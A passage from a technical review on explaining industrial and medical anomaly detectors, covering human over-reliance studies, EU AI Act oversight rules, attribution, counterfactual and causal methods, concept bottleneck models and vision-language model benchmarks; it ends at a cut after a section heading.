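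More worryingly, readers as a whole rated wrong explanations about as highly as right ones. Someone who can't tell the two apart can't use an explanation to decide when to trust the system. Cabitza and colleagues do not report separately how often residents and specialists switched to a wrong diagnosis, so their results show who trusted the AI more but not who over-relied on it.

The evidence therefore partly supports the first hypothesis, that novices trust the detector too much. Less experienced people usually make more errors when the advice is wrong, but experts make many too, and some of the difference comes from skill rather than trust. The second hypothesis, that experts trust the detector too little, has little support. Experts do reject correct advice, but in studies that compared them with less experienced people, they did so about as often or less often. Experts express more scepticism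 about AI than they show when acting on its advice.

### What different people need to know

If experts and novices differ mainly in what they can check, they need different explanations. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* is a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025. The project's partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden developed prototypes for power plants, pulp mills and electronics factories, and tested them with their intended users.

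According to the guidebook, experts want to verify quickly whether an alarm from machine sensors is meaningful, while less experienced operators want guidance on what to do. Inspection operators, who pass or fail finished electronics, want to know which inspection criterion the product failed, which component is responsible and where the fault is in the image. The guidebook has no profile of a process engineer, but it covers people who adjust a plant's settings, and they think in terms of causes. Ordinary attributions often rely on correlations, so they may not match how these people understand the process.

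The table applies these needs to a bracket with a dark spot. The row for the process engineer extends the guidebook's points about causes and past cases to that job.

| Person | Question | Useful explanation for the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | What should I do now? | "This may be oil. Wipe it and look again. If the mark stays, call a supervisor." |
| Expert | Is the alarm real? | The marked spot, the detector's uncertainty and similar earlier alarms |
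| Line operator | Does this part pass? | The rule on surface marks, the location of the spot and a picture of an acceptable surface |
| Process engineer | Why is this happening, and how do we stop it? | How many brackets have had the spot since the last change to the washing station |

A map alone is closest to what the expert needs. The novice's instruction is the easiest to follow but also the most dangerous if it is wrong, because a novice may not recognise that the spot is corrosion. Adding a check to the instruction, such as wiping the part, lets the novice find out whether it is corrosion without expert knowledge.

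In the power plant tests, operators rated a list of the most important sensor readings as the most helpful feature, because it would direct a colleague in the plant to the fault. They wanted the system to raise alerts but leave decisions to them, and they preferred to open the explanations when they needed them. Circuit board inspectors liked having a heatmap with a reference image. These are opinions about prototypes, and what people say about a system may not match how they use it, as with Gaube's radiologists.

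Another difference, according to the guidebook, is that developers treat the detector and the method that explains it as separate models, but operators often don't. An operator who sees a badly placed heatmap may conclude that the detector is wrong, as many people did with the misplaced red boxes. The guidebook recommends evaluating the two separately. It also recommends taking operators' experience into account when their feedback is used for retraining. That seems reasonable, but the mammography results suggest that even a very experienced person's agreement with the system is weak confirmation if they have already seen its answer.

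*Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* instead proposes interfaces that vary the amount of detail in an explanation according to the detector's uncertainty and the hazard involved. This could spare an expert a long explanation for a routine alarm and give a novice more help with a risky one. The paper presents two prototype interfaces and a plan for evaluating them, but no evidence yet that they improve decisions.

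### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As the EXPLAIN guidebook points out, those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of the available interpretation tools. Article 14 also requires the system to enable them to remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output.

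The Act has no matching clause about people who reject correct output. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, describes both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion. The Act's emphasis on over-reliance fits the evidence fairly well, since wrong advice misled people at every level of experience. Awareness may not be enough, however, because wrong advice misled even the wary radiologists in Gaube's first study.

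Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of high-risk systems. The obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Obligations apply from |
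|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that EU product-safety law regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. Diagnostic software classed as a regulated medical device would most likely fall under the later date. A camera that only checks the finish of brackets is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 14 would not apply to it.

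## Can comparison with a normal case explain an anomaly?

A picture of an acceptable surface helps a line operator because it shows how the bracket should have looked. Sipple and Youssef draw on psychological research in which people understood an explanation better when it covered why one thing happened instead of another. For an anomaly, that means explaining why this reading occurred instead of a normal one. The explanation depends on which normal reading one chooses for the comparison, as in their example of a machine with two normal ways of running.

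Suppose a pump's temperature is 2 standard deviations above its average in normal running, and its vibration is 4 above. A detector that adds the squares of these deviations gives the pump a score of 2² + 4² = 20, and vibration accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of it. But the pump was under heavy load at the time, which is rare. Under heavy load, vibration is normally 3.5 standard deviations above its overall average, while temperature stays at its overall average.

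| Compared with | Temperature difference | Vibration difference | Score | Share due to vibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All normal running | 2 | 4 | 20 | 80% |
| Normal running under heavy load | 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 6% |

Both shares are correct. The pump is shaking much more than usual, but for a pump under heavy load, its heat is more unusual than its shaking.

Even if 80% is the right share, vibration may not be the cause. A lack of lubricant could raise both readings, because metal then rubs on metal and the bearing gets hotter and vibrates more. If a fan kept the temperature down to 1 standard deviation above average, vibration's share would rise to 16/17, or 94%, even though the fault was the same.

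### Integrated gradients

Sipple and Youssef's method chooses the normal reading automatically. Their detector's output F is close to 1 for normal readings and close to 0 for anomalous ones, the reverse of an anomaly score. The method has five steps:

1. Collect the training readings for which F is close to 1.
2. Group readings that lie close together, so that each way of running the machine forms its own group.
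3. Keep a few readings from every group, so that common ways of running don't crowd out rare ones.
4. Find the kept reading x′ that is nearest to the anomaly x.
5. Use integrated gradients to divide the difference between F(x′) and F(x) among the sensors.

The attribution for sensor d is

B_d = (x′_d − x_d) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_d dα, with the slope taken at x + α(x′ − x)

The integral is the average slope of F along the line from the anomaly (α = 0) to the normal reading (α = 1), and the attributions add up to F(x′) − F(x).

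For the pump, let t be the temperature, v the vibration and F = 1 − (t² + v²)/20. F is 0 at the anomaly (2, 4) and 1 at the normal reading (0, 0). The slope for temperature is −t/10, which averages −0.1 along the line. Multiplying by the change in temperature, −2, gives 0.2. For vibration, the average slope is −0.2 and the change is −4, which gives 0.8. As before, temperature gets 20% and vibration 80%.

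The method is more useful for a neural network, where nobody can read the shares off a formula. The slope of F can be almost zero far from normal, because a slightly less extreme reading is still plainly anomalous. Sipple and Youssef suspect that LIME did worse in their experiment because it fits its simple formula close to the anomaly.

### How well the attributions matched technicians' judgement

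They tested the method on the office ventilation unit with the faulty temperature sensor, and on a light aircraft whose fuel pump partly failed in flight. For each fault, expert technicians marked the relevant readings. If they marked n readings, each got a target value β of 1/n, and all others got 0. The technicians had found it impractical to rank the marked readings by importance. With D readings in total, the attribution error is

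error = (1/D) × Σ |B_d − β_d|

| Data | Number of readings | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation unit | 12 | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Aircraft | 16 | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% |

Integrated gradients had the lowest error on both, but these errors are larger than they seem. An explanation that assigned zero to every reading would have an error of 1/12, or 8.3%, on the ventilation unit. If the attributions add up to 1, an error of 7.5% means that at least 55% of the attribution went to the readings the technicians had marked. For SHAP's 13.1% error, that share could be as low as 21%.

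The data contain hundreds of anomalous readings but only two faults, so the results may not carry over to other machines. The experiment also compared attribution methods, not ways of choosing the normal reading, so it doesn't show that the nearest normal reading makes the best explanation.

The distance measure determines which reading is nearest. In *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023) discuss this problem for COIN, a method that finds normal cases near the anomaly, sorts them into groups and averages the explanations over the groups. Finding a suitable distance, they point out, amounts to building a second anomaly detector. Averaging can also confuse the user. Averaging the pump's two comparisons with equal weight would assign vibration 43% of the blame, which is wrong both for the pump in general and for the pump under load.

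Attribution within a recording also cannot reveal a cause that lies outside it. In *Interpreting Outliers in Time Series Data through Decoding Autoencoder*, Knab, Marton and colleagues used 18,412 force recordings from a production line at a German car-parts plant, and applied four attribution methods to one faulty recording. Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all emphasised the same late stretch, where the force visibly departed from its usual pattern, while layer-wise relevance propagation spread the importance more widely. The agreement among three methods makes it more credible that the force went wrong in that stretch. But the recordings cover only one of several processes on the line, and some parts that failed the final test may be faulty because of another process.

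### Several normal versions of one image

For images, a program can show the normal case instead of listing differences. In *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024), one detector learns that red digits are normal, and so is the digit one in any colour. A green seven is therefore anomalous. A heatmap marks the horizontal bar that distinguishes the seven from a one, but does not show that the colour matters too. The paper's method instead produces two counterfactual images, a red seven and a green digit one. Either image alone would show only one of the two ways the digit could have been normal.

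A network called the generator makes these images. It receives the anomalous image, a target anomaly score and a number k that selects one way of changing the image. Its training rewards it for meeting five conditions:

- The detector gives the new image roughly the target score.
- A second network cannot tell the new image from real ones.
- If the target is the score the image already has, the image stays the same.
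- The generator can turn the new image back into the original.
- A third network can tell from the two images which k the generator used.

The third and fourth conditions discourage unnecessary changes. The fifth stops the generator from making the same change for every k.

The table gives results for the detector that produced some of the best counterfactuals. This detector learned from normal images and from a large collection of unrelated images that served as examples of anomalies.

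| Images | AUROC, counterfactuals against normal images | Distance from normal images | Correct guesses of k | AUROC after training on counterfactuals | AUROC after training on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.720 | 43% | 94.3% | 0.913 | 0.977 |
| Coloured digits | 0.556 | 56% | 99.4% | 0.806 | 0.971 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 0.475 | 116% | 93.0% | 0.590 | 0.960 |
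| Traffic signs | 0.502 | 110% | 98.8% | 0.901 | 0.943 |

In the first column of results, 0.5 is ideal because it means the detector can't distinguish counterfactuals from normal images. The distance is a statistical measure of realism. At 100%, the counterfactuals are as far from normal images as the anomalies are. For the last two columns, the researchers trained the detector once on counterfactuals and once on real normal images, then compared how well it found anomalies.

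The photographs show that acceptance by the detector is not enough. The detector scored the altered photographs much like normal ones, but a detector trained on the altered ones did little better than chance, so they evidently lacked much of what makes real photographs normal. The 93.0% for guessing k is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when ships were the normal class, the two versions differed mainly in the background, such as the colour of the water. A change of background is not a second reason for the alarm.

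The explanations also depend on how good the detector is. The deep one-class model, trained without example anomalies, had an AUROC of only 0.769 on the coloured digits, and its counterfactuals were the worst. On plain digits, some of them were almost identical to the anomaly.

A bad counterfactual can still be informative. Liznerski and colleagues trained a classifier with only blue digits as examples of anomalies, and its AUROC on anomalies of all colours was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for the detector trained on unrelated images. When they generated normal versions of a yellow eight and a cyan five, the results did not look normal to a person. An engineer could have guessed from these results that the classifier had learned too little about colours other than blue.

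None of these tests involved manufactured parts or medical scans, and Liznerski and colleagues leave subtle defects to future work. They also did not test whether the images help anyone make a decision.

### A normal version that no repair would produce

One of the counterfactuals turns a sign that ends an 80 km/h restriction into a sign that imposes an 80 km/h limit. The change is small, but it reverses the sign's meaning for a driver. The detector accepts the result because speed signs were its normal class.

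Similar problems would arise in a factory or a hospital. A counterfactual of a cracked casting would show smooth metal, but welding the crack would leave a seam, which the detector might also flag. A counterfactual brain scan would replace a tumour with healthy tissue, whereas surgery leaves a cavity. Such images help a person see what is different by showing what the detector would have accepted, but they don't show how the part or patient will look after repair or treatment, or which repair or treatment to choose.

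With sensor readings, a counterfactual can even suggest the wrong repair. Suppose the pump's detector raises an alarm when the score is above 9. Both of these readings would just stop the alarm:

| | Temperature | Vibration | Score | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present reading | 2 | 4 | 20 | – |
| Less vibration only | 2 | 2.24 | 9 | 1.76 |
| Less of both | 1.34 | 2.68 | 9 | 1.98 |

A program that searches for the smallest total change would recommend reducing only the vibration. A technician could do that by putting rubber pads under the pump, and the alarm would stop while the bearing stayed dry. Fresh lubricant would lower both readings. To select that change, the program would need the information that both readings depend on lubrication.

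### Finding the cause with a causal graph

Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, give a program this kind of knowledge. They object to ordinary attributions because a feature can accompany an outlier without causing it, for instance when both have a common cause. Their method needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. It also needs a formula for each variable,

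xⱼ = fⱼ(direct causes of j, Nⱼ)

where Nⱼ stands for everything that affects variable j apart from the causes in the graph.

Suppose the pump also has an oil-pressure sensor, and engineers know that when oil pressure falls by 1 standard deviation, vibration rises by 1 and temperature by 0.5. If oil pressure is 4 below normal, the formulas predict a vibration of 4 and a temperature of 2, exactly as observed. Neither N is unusual, so nearly all the blame for the vibration goes to oil pressure. If oil pressure had been normal with the same vibration reading, the blame would have gone to something that affects vibration directly, such as a loose mounting. Distinguishing the two cases requires both the graph and the extra sensor.

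To calculate the blame, the method measures how rare the outcome is:

S = −log P(an outcome at least this extreme)

It then lets one N after another vary as it normally would and records how much less likely the outcome becomes after each change. Because the result can depend on the order, the method averages over all orders, as SHAP does. The resulting contributions add up to S.

Suppose a pipe leaks exactly when its seal is worn and the water pressure is high. The seal is worn on 1 day in 100 and the pressure is independently high on 1 day in 10, so the probability of a leak on any given day is 1 in 1,000. The seal contributes log 100 and the pressure log 10, which add up to log 1,000. The seal therefore gets two thirds of the blame and the pressure one third, because a worn seal is rarer than high pressure.

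Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random causal graphs with simulated faults. It ranked the causes better than a simple rule that picks the variables furthest from their averages. When the researchers removed up to 40% of the graphs' arrows, the method's rankings became worse, but still no worse than the simple rule's. The simulations used only linear formulas, and the researchers warn that the method may fail if the formulas have the wrong form.

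They also applied it to four days of extreme flow in March 2019 at a river station in England, just below the point where three rivers meet. The method attributed the extremes mostly to high flows at the three stations upstream. This result is sensible but modest, because heavy rain had probably swollen the rivers and rain was not among the measured variables. The method can only find root causes among the variables included in the graph. Without the oil-pressure sensor, it could not have identified lubrication as the cause.

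### Working with less causal knowledge

Few plants have a complete graph with a reliable formula for every variable. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024) criticises the method for needing both, and for relying on the formulas at extreme values, where few data support them. The published version (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small anomaly is unlikely to have caused a larger one if the graph has at most one route between any two variables.

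A similar result from Budhathoki and colleagues applies to the pump. If the readings follow a bell curve, temperature is at least 2 standard deviations from average in about 4.6% of normal readings, and vibration is at least 4 standard deviations from average in about 0.0063%. Even if such extreme vibration occurred only at these unusual temperatures, it would occur in only about 1 in 700 of those readings. So as long as the pump's normal relationships hold, heat alone is unlikely to have caused the vibration. The vibration could still have caused the heat, or a lubrication failure could have caused both.

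Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. Budhathoki's graphs don't allow feedback loops, but many machines contain them, as when a hot bearing thins its oil, which increases friction and makes the bearing hotter. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda, 2025) shows that if the formulas are linear and the disturbance is strong enough, one can still find a shortlist of possible causes, consisting of the true cause and any variable that directly affects it and lies on a loop with it. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) also allows for faults in the link between two variables, such as a blocked pipe that keeps oil from reaching a bearing although the oil pump works.

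*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) criticizes earlier causal methods for mostly identifying where an anomaly originates, not how it occurs. An analysis may trace an anomaly to the oil pressure reading, much as a heatmap locates a fault in a photograph, without showing whether the pressure really dropped or the gauge is broken. The 2026 method tries to distinguish such measurement errors from real changes in how the machine works.

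### A rolling mill and a power plant

A comparison of explanation methods on an industrial process suggests that counterfactuals are not always dependable. In *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues simulated a mill that thins steel strip between four sets of rollers. Their data had 42 variables and four types of fault, including extra friction at the rollers and weak motors. An autoencoder was the best of eight detectors, but it caught only about half of the roller faults.

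They explained the alarms with SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. To measure faithfulness, they repeatedly replaced 20 variables with normal values and checked whether the anomaly score changed as the attributions implied. SHAP did best with every detector. Counterfactuals did worst overall, beating LIME only on the autoencoders. Counterfactuals were also the slowest to compute, and small changes in the readings could change them a lot, probably because the search for them is partly random.

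Counterfactuals may have done poorly on faithfulness partly because the researchers scored each one by using the difference between it and the anomaly as an attribution. In the pump example, the counterfactual with the smallest total change doesn't change temperature, so temperature would get an attribution of zero. But returning temperature to normal lowers the anomaly score by 4, so the test would count the zero as a mistake. The instability is a more serious problem, because a mill's crew could get different advice for two nearly identical alarms.

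Dix, Koltermann and colleagues used a simpler comparison in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, which reports one of the power plant tests that the EXPLAIN guidebook summarises. They built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit of the coal-fired plant at Boxberg in Germany, using ten years of its records. An autoencoder finds the anomalies, and a chart shows how much each sensor signal contributed. When an operator selects a signal, the dashboard draws its actual course in blue and the autoencoder's reconstruction, an estimate of the normal course, in red. This needs no search for the smallest change. But if the autoencoder copies part of the fault, as Bouman and Heskes showed it can, the red line will show that part too.

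In September 2023, the researchers interviewed five operators, whose experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. Most rated the comparison of actual and normal trends "absolutely helpful". The plant's existing screens don't show this comparison directly, so operators have to look up a sensor's limits in another part of the control system. The demonstration ran on stored data, and nobody measured whether the comparison helped operators find faults faster or more accurately.

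The dashboard comes closest to explaining causes when it shows earlier anomalies in which the same signals had similar errors. If a field operator had traced one of them to a clogged coal mill, the crew would have a good first guess for the new alarm. That guess would depend on the operator having inspected the mill and recorded what was wrong. One field operator told the researchers that an engine may make a strange noise that only someone standing in front of it can hear.

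## Can the detector say in words what is wrong?

Operators using the Boxberg dashboard have to put the difference between its two curves into words themselves. An experienced operator can do that, but a new inspector may not know whether a mark on a hazelnut is a hole, a crack or a stain. Some recent systems therefore output a name or a description along with the map. The words help only if they are correct, and they explain the alarm only if they describe what raised the score.

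### Concepts between the image and the verdict

A concept bottleneck model is a network that computes its verdict from a short list of properties people can name, called concepts. One part of the network, g, turns the image x into a number for each concept, ĉ = g(x). Another part, f, turns these numbers into the verdict, y = f(ĉ). Since f doesn't receive the image, a property that isn't on the list can affect the verdict only by changing the number for a listed concept.

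Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this idea to manufactured parts and called the system CONVAD. For hazelnuts, its concepts include "hole", "visible ink", "dark interior" and "uneven tone". Many concepts occur on good items as well as on defective ones, so the verdict depends on how they combine. Concept j contributes

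δⱼ = wⱼ × ĉⱼ

to the anomaly score, where wⱼ is a weight learned in training and ĉⱼ is the concept's activation. In the example below, a positive activation means that the network treats the concept as present and a negative one that it treats it as absent. The explanation lists the concepts in order of the size of their contributions.

Suppose there are only three concepts and a nut arrives with a small hole that the network has missed.

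| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | −1.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Smooth shell | 1.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Uneven tone | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The contributions add up to −1.7, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.7) ≈ 0.15 that the nut is anomalous, so it passes. But the list shows the inspector that the verdict rests mainly on the absence of a hole, which anyone can check by looking at the nut. When the inspector marks the hole as present, CONVAD replaces the activation with the 95th-percentile value from the training data. If that value is 3.0, the hole contributes 4.5, the total rises to 4.3 and the probability to 0.99, so the verdict changes without any retraining.

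Checking every concept on every part would take too long, so Stropeni and colleagues order the concepts by uncertainty. The inspector starts with the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. In the example, that is the hole, at 0.27.

They tested corrections by inserting the annotated value of each concept. Detection improved on most MVTec AD products as they corrected more concepts, but it got worse on transistors and toothbrushes, which have few concepts. The improvement is probably larger than an inspector would achieve, because the annotations came from a vision-language model that had been told whether each item was defective and what the defect was. Each corrected concept could therefore contain some information about the right verdict, which nobody knows when a new part arrives.

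If the last step is a weighted sum, as in the example, the list gives each concept's exact contribution to the score. But the paper's supplement describes this step as a small network with eight neurons. If those neurons lie between the concepts and the score, the products of weight and activation only approximate each concept's effect. Even an exact list wouldn't show why "uneven tone" had an activation of 2.0. That number could depend on image grain, as D2Neighbors' scores did.

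### A separate branch for the map

The concepts have no location, so CONVAD draws its map with a second branch, a student–teacher system in which the concept network is the teacher.

The map branch can also flag an image by itself. It takes the strongest value on the map and compares it with a threshold, giving 1 if the value reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The final score is

s = max(map verdict, concept probability)

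If the map branch flags the hazelnut in the example before anyone makes a correction, the score is 1 even though the concept probability is 0.15. The inspector then sees an alarm alongside a list of concepts that mostly indicate a normal hazelnut. According to Stropeni and colleagues, the concept branch determines the final prediction in 88–91% of cases, so the list does not explain the prediction in the other 9–12%.

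This arrangement protects against defects that the concepts miss, but it discards some of the map's information. When the researchers trained CONVAD without real defects, the AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.90 for the map branch alone, 0.77 for the concept branch and 0.81 for the two combined. The combined score is probably lower than the map branch's because the map branch contributes only a yes or no, so every image it flags gets the same score. A learned combination reached 0.91, but its output matched the concept branch's on 77% of images instead of 87%. Stropeni and colleagues kept the version with the lower AUROC because the concept list explains only the concept branch.

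### Did the explanations help people?

Stropeni and colleagues compared CONVAD with AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, two vision-language models adapted to detect anomalies and describe them in sentences. Thirty-two people gave 582 responses online. For each image, they saw the product, the model's prediction and explanation, and a heatmap if the model produced one. They then said whether the prediction seemed correct (yes, no or unsure) and whether the explanation was helpful (yes, partly or no).

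When a person found an explanation at least partly helpful, the researchers counted it as effective if the person judged the prediction correctly and misleading if they judged it wrongly. "Misleading" therefore covers both over-reliance and under-reliance. All other responses counted as useless.

| | AnomalyGPT | Anomaly-OV | CONVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 33.2% | 60.7% | 73.5% |
| Misleading | 18.4% | 11.7% | 3.1% |
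| Useless | 48.4% | 27.6% | 23.5% |
| Rated fully helpful | 33.2% | 59.2% | 55.6% |

People rated Anomaly-OV's sentences about as helpful as CONVAD's concepts, but after reading the sentences they misjudged the prediction more often. If the responses were split evenly among the three systems, about six of CONVAD's explanations and 23 of Anomaly-OV's were misleading.

The participants were graduate students and researchers, and they did not need inspection experience. The three systems mostly explained different images, with only 7.7% reused, and the study did not equalise how often each system was right. That matters because the scores for effective and misleading explanations depend partly on the system's accuracy. If people accepted every prediction and called every explanation helpful, a system that was right 97% of the time would score 97% effective and 3% misleading, and one that was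 right 80% of the time would score 80% and 20%, even if their explanations were equally good.

No group in the study saw only the prediction, or only the prediction and the heatmap, so it is unknown how much the concepts contributed. CONVAD and AnomalyGPT came with heatmaps, but Anomaly-OV does not produce them. A heatmap was evidently not enough, since AnomalyGPT did worst by a wide margin.

### What a vocabulary costs

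CONVAD needs examples of holes to learn what "hole" looks like. The researchers had the model Gemma 3 describe 5% of the images, chosen to cover every type of defect, and extract up to five concepts from each description. They merged similar concepts until fewer than 50 remained, and a vision-language model then marked which ones each image showed. On a sample of 400 images, these marks agreed with a person's in 91.3% of cases. That figure makes the marks look more reliable than they are, because most concepts are absent from most images and are easy to mark as absent. On hazelnuts, when the model marked a defect-related concept as present, it was right only about 71% of the time on average, and it missed about 28% of the cases where one was present.

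A plant without defective parts can have an image generator add scratches and dents to photographs of good ones. Detection then suffers:

| Training data for CONVAD | AUROC on MVTec AD |
|---|---|
| Good parts and artificial defects | 0.81 |
| The same, plus one real example of each type of defect | 0.87 |
| All available real defects | 0.96 |

PatchCore reached 0.86 with the same small borrowed network and no defects to train on. CONVAD's scores also varied widely around the average. Trained on artificial defects, it reached 0.99 on hazelnuts but 0.66 on metal nuts, because the network placed most of the real metal-nut defects among the normal examples. Adding one real example of each defect raised the metal-nut score to 0.84, and adding three raised it to 0.89, so a few scrapped parts are worth keeping.

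The generator also needs an expert's list of defects, which training on normal data was meant to make unnecessary. If a nut has mould and no concept covers mould, the map branch may still flag it, but the list can only offer the nearest concepts it has, perhaps "uneven tone", which would be true but wouldn't tell the inspector what the problem is.

### Sentences from a vision-language model

A vision-language model generates its answer one word at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list. An image encoder turns the photograph into vectors, which a language model receives together with the question. The language model picks each word based on the image, the question and the words before it. To teach such a model about defects, developers can paste an artificial defect into a photograph and pair the edited photograph with a sentence stating what changed and where. *ADClaw* gives AnomalyGPT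 as an example of this method.

The same process explains how a model can describe a defect fluently without identifying what led to its verdict. Suppose glare on a hazelnut leads the model to answer that the nut is defective. The next words have to describe a defect, and if most of the defective hazelnuts in its training text were cracked, "crack" is a likely next word. The description is specific and may even be true, if the nut happens to be cracked, but it doesn't mention the glare that caused the verdict.

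Some systems compute the score outside the language model. When AnomalyGPT has a reference photograph of a good part, it scores each patch by comparing the patch with that photograph, much as PatchCore does with its memory bank. The score therefore cannot come from the sentence that the language model writes.

Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, tested explanations by changing the evidence they cited. In their example, a model identifies an object in a photograph as a racket because of its strings. An image editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, and the researchers ask again. The model gives the same answer and still cites the strings. A model may validly keep its answer if other evidence supports it, but it may not keep citing something that is gone. For each change, Ding and colleagues multiply two marks:

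consistency = answer fits the new image (0 or 1) × explanation fits the new image (0 or 1)

The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.60 across 300 pairs of images and questions, and the worst averaged 0.44. The scores depend somewhat on which language model does the marking, since Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 0.54 with a different one. The images showed everyday scenes, traffic and spatial puzzles, and no one has run the test on defects. A model can also fail because it missed the change rather than because it explained it badly, though an inspector would be misled either way.

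ADClaw, which writes and runs small programs to inspect a part, reduces this risk by fixing the score, verdict and location before it generates any explanation. The explanation must then identify the recorded measurements that support the verdict. In one example, the system first flags a possible missing screw, counts the parts, finds them all present and then identifies a broken washer from its shape. A reader can check each of those steps. The language model still writes the final text, so it could misreport a measurement, but the record would show the mistake.

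### Better at describing defects than at finding them

MMAD is the standard test for such models in industry. It has 8,366 images and 39,672 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, five about the anomaly and two about the product. *Inspect Before You Decide*, from November 2026, compares its own system, EVAD, with other models and people. The table adds ADClaw's results, also from November.

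| Correct answers | Is there a defect? | Where is it? | Which description fits? | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 95.2% | 92.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Other people | 86.9% | 85.6% | 71.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 76.0% | 75.8% |
| AnomalyGPT | 65.6% | 28.0% | 36.9% | 36.5% |
| EVAD | 78.9% | 71.6% | 78.2% | 81.4% |
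| ADClaw | 75.0% | 76.2% | 80.7% | 82.1% |

The best systems have overtaken non-experts on average, and *AD-Copilot*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), reports a slightly higher average of 82.3%. But every model is worse than non-experts at deciding whether there is a defect and at locating it, even though all except AnomalyGPT choose the right description more often. Questions about the product also raise the averages. GPT-5.5 names the product correctly 95.2% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the experts. General models newer than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have narrowed these gaps.

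A model can get better at naming defects without getting better at detecting them. On one of MMAD's four image collections, EVAD's closer inspection raised the share of defect types it named correctly from 58.4% to 73.1%, but its accuracy in deciding whether there was a defect fell from 82.4% to 80.8%. *InspectorGPT* (2026) points out that training a model to reason about anomalies can make it worse at detecting them than it was before. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happens because general models encode the test and reference photographs separately and compare them only in terms of language, so they miss differences too subtle to put into words.

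Older models also explained anomalies better than they found them in photographs from outside the factory. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) collected 361 photographs from Reddit, most of them showing something odd, such as an object in the wrong place. When the models were told what the anomaly was, they correctly explained why it was odd in 81–91% of cases. When they had to find and describe it themselves, the best F1 score was 0.57. A convincing explanation of why something is wrong is therefore poor evidence that the model could have found it without being told.

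Multiple-choice questions are also easier than real inspection, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises MMAD for this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*, instead checked free text against the known type and location of each defect, using two scores. Both are zero if the verdict is wrong. If it is right, then for an image with one defect:

- Correctness starts at 1 and loses 0.5 for one wrong claim or 0.75 for two.
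- Completeness starts at 0.5 and gains 0.25 for each correct claim.

Suppose a nut has a hole at the top left. The description "There is a scratch at the top left" gets 0.5 for correctness and 0.75 for completeness. "This nut is defective" gets 1 for correctness, because it contains no wrong claim, but only 0.5 for completeness. Wang and colleagues call their correctness score "faithfulness", but it compares the text with the defect, not with what drove the model's output. A model that flagged the nut because of glare and then happened to output "hole, top left" would get full marks on both scores.

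Wang and colleagues scored 11,586 explanations from 11 models and confirmed the ranking with two experts' ratings of a smaller set. Models built for anomaly detection did not consistently explain better than general ones. They also cite evidence that GPT-4o, used as a judge, rewards fluent explanations that are factually wrong. People in Stropeni's study seem to have had a similar weakness, since they found some sentences helpful even though those sentences left them with the wrong verdict.

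### Medical images

Descriptions of medical images have similar problems. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) tested ten models for hallucinations, meaning statements that the image does not support, by asking them questions about 1,000 images from five types of imaging. Results differed substantially between types of image and types of question, and the differences among the best models were small enough that they could be due to chance. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model with a high overall rank will be reliable on, say, chest X-rays.

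Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RadSight*, looked for the source of such errors with a much larger test of 1.13 million samples, whose tasks include anomaly detection, location and report writing. They trace unreliable diagnoses to weak perception of basic visual features. If they are right, training a model to write better reports won't help much until it can detect what is in the scan. Their own system learns fine visual detail before diagnosis.

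*MEDIC-AD* (2026) also starts with perception, adding internal tokens that learn to represent lesions. It detected abnormalities in brain MRI, head CT and COVID-19 images from datasets it had not trained on, and did so better than medical models and general models such as GPT-4o, which is now old. That test measured only detection, so it doesn't show whether the system's words match what the tokens responded to.

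### Does the text affect the decision?

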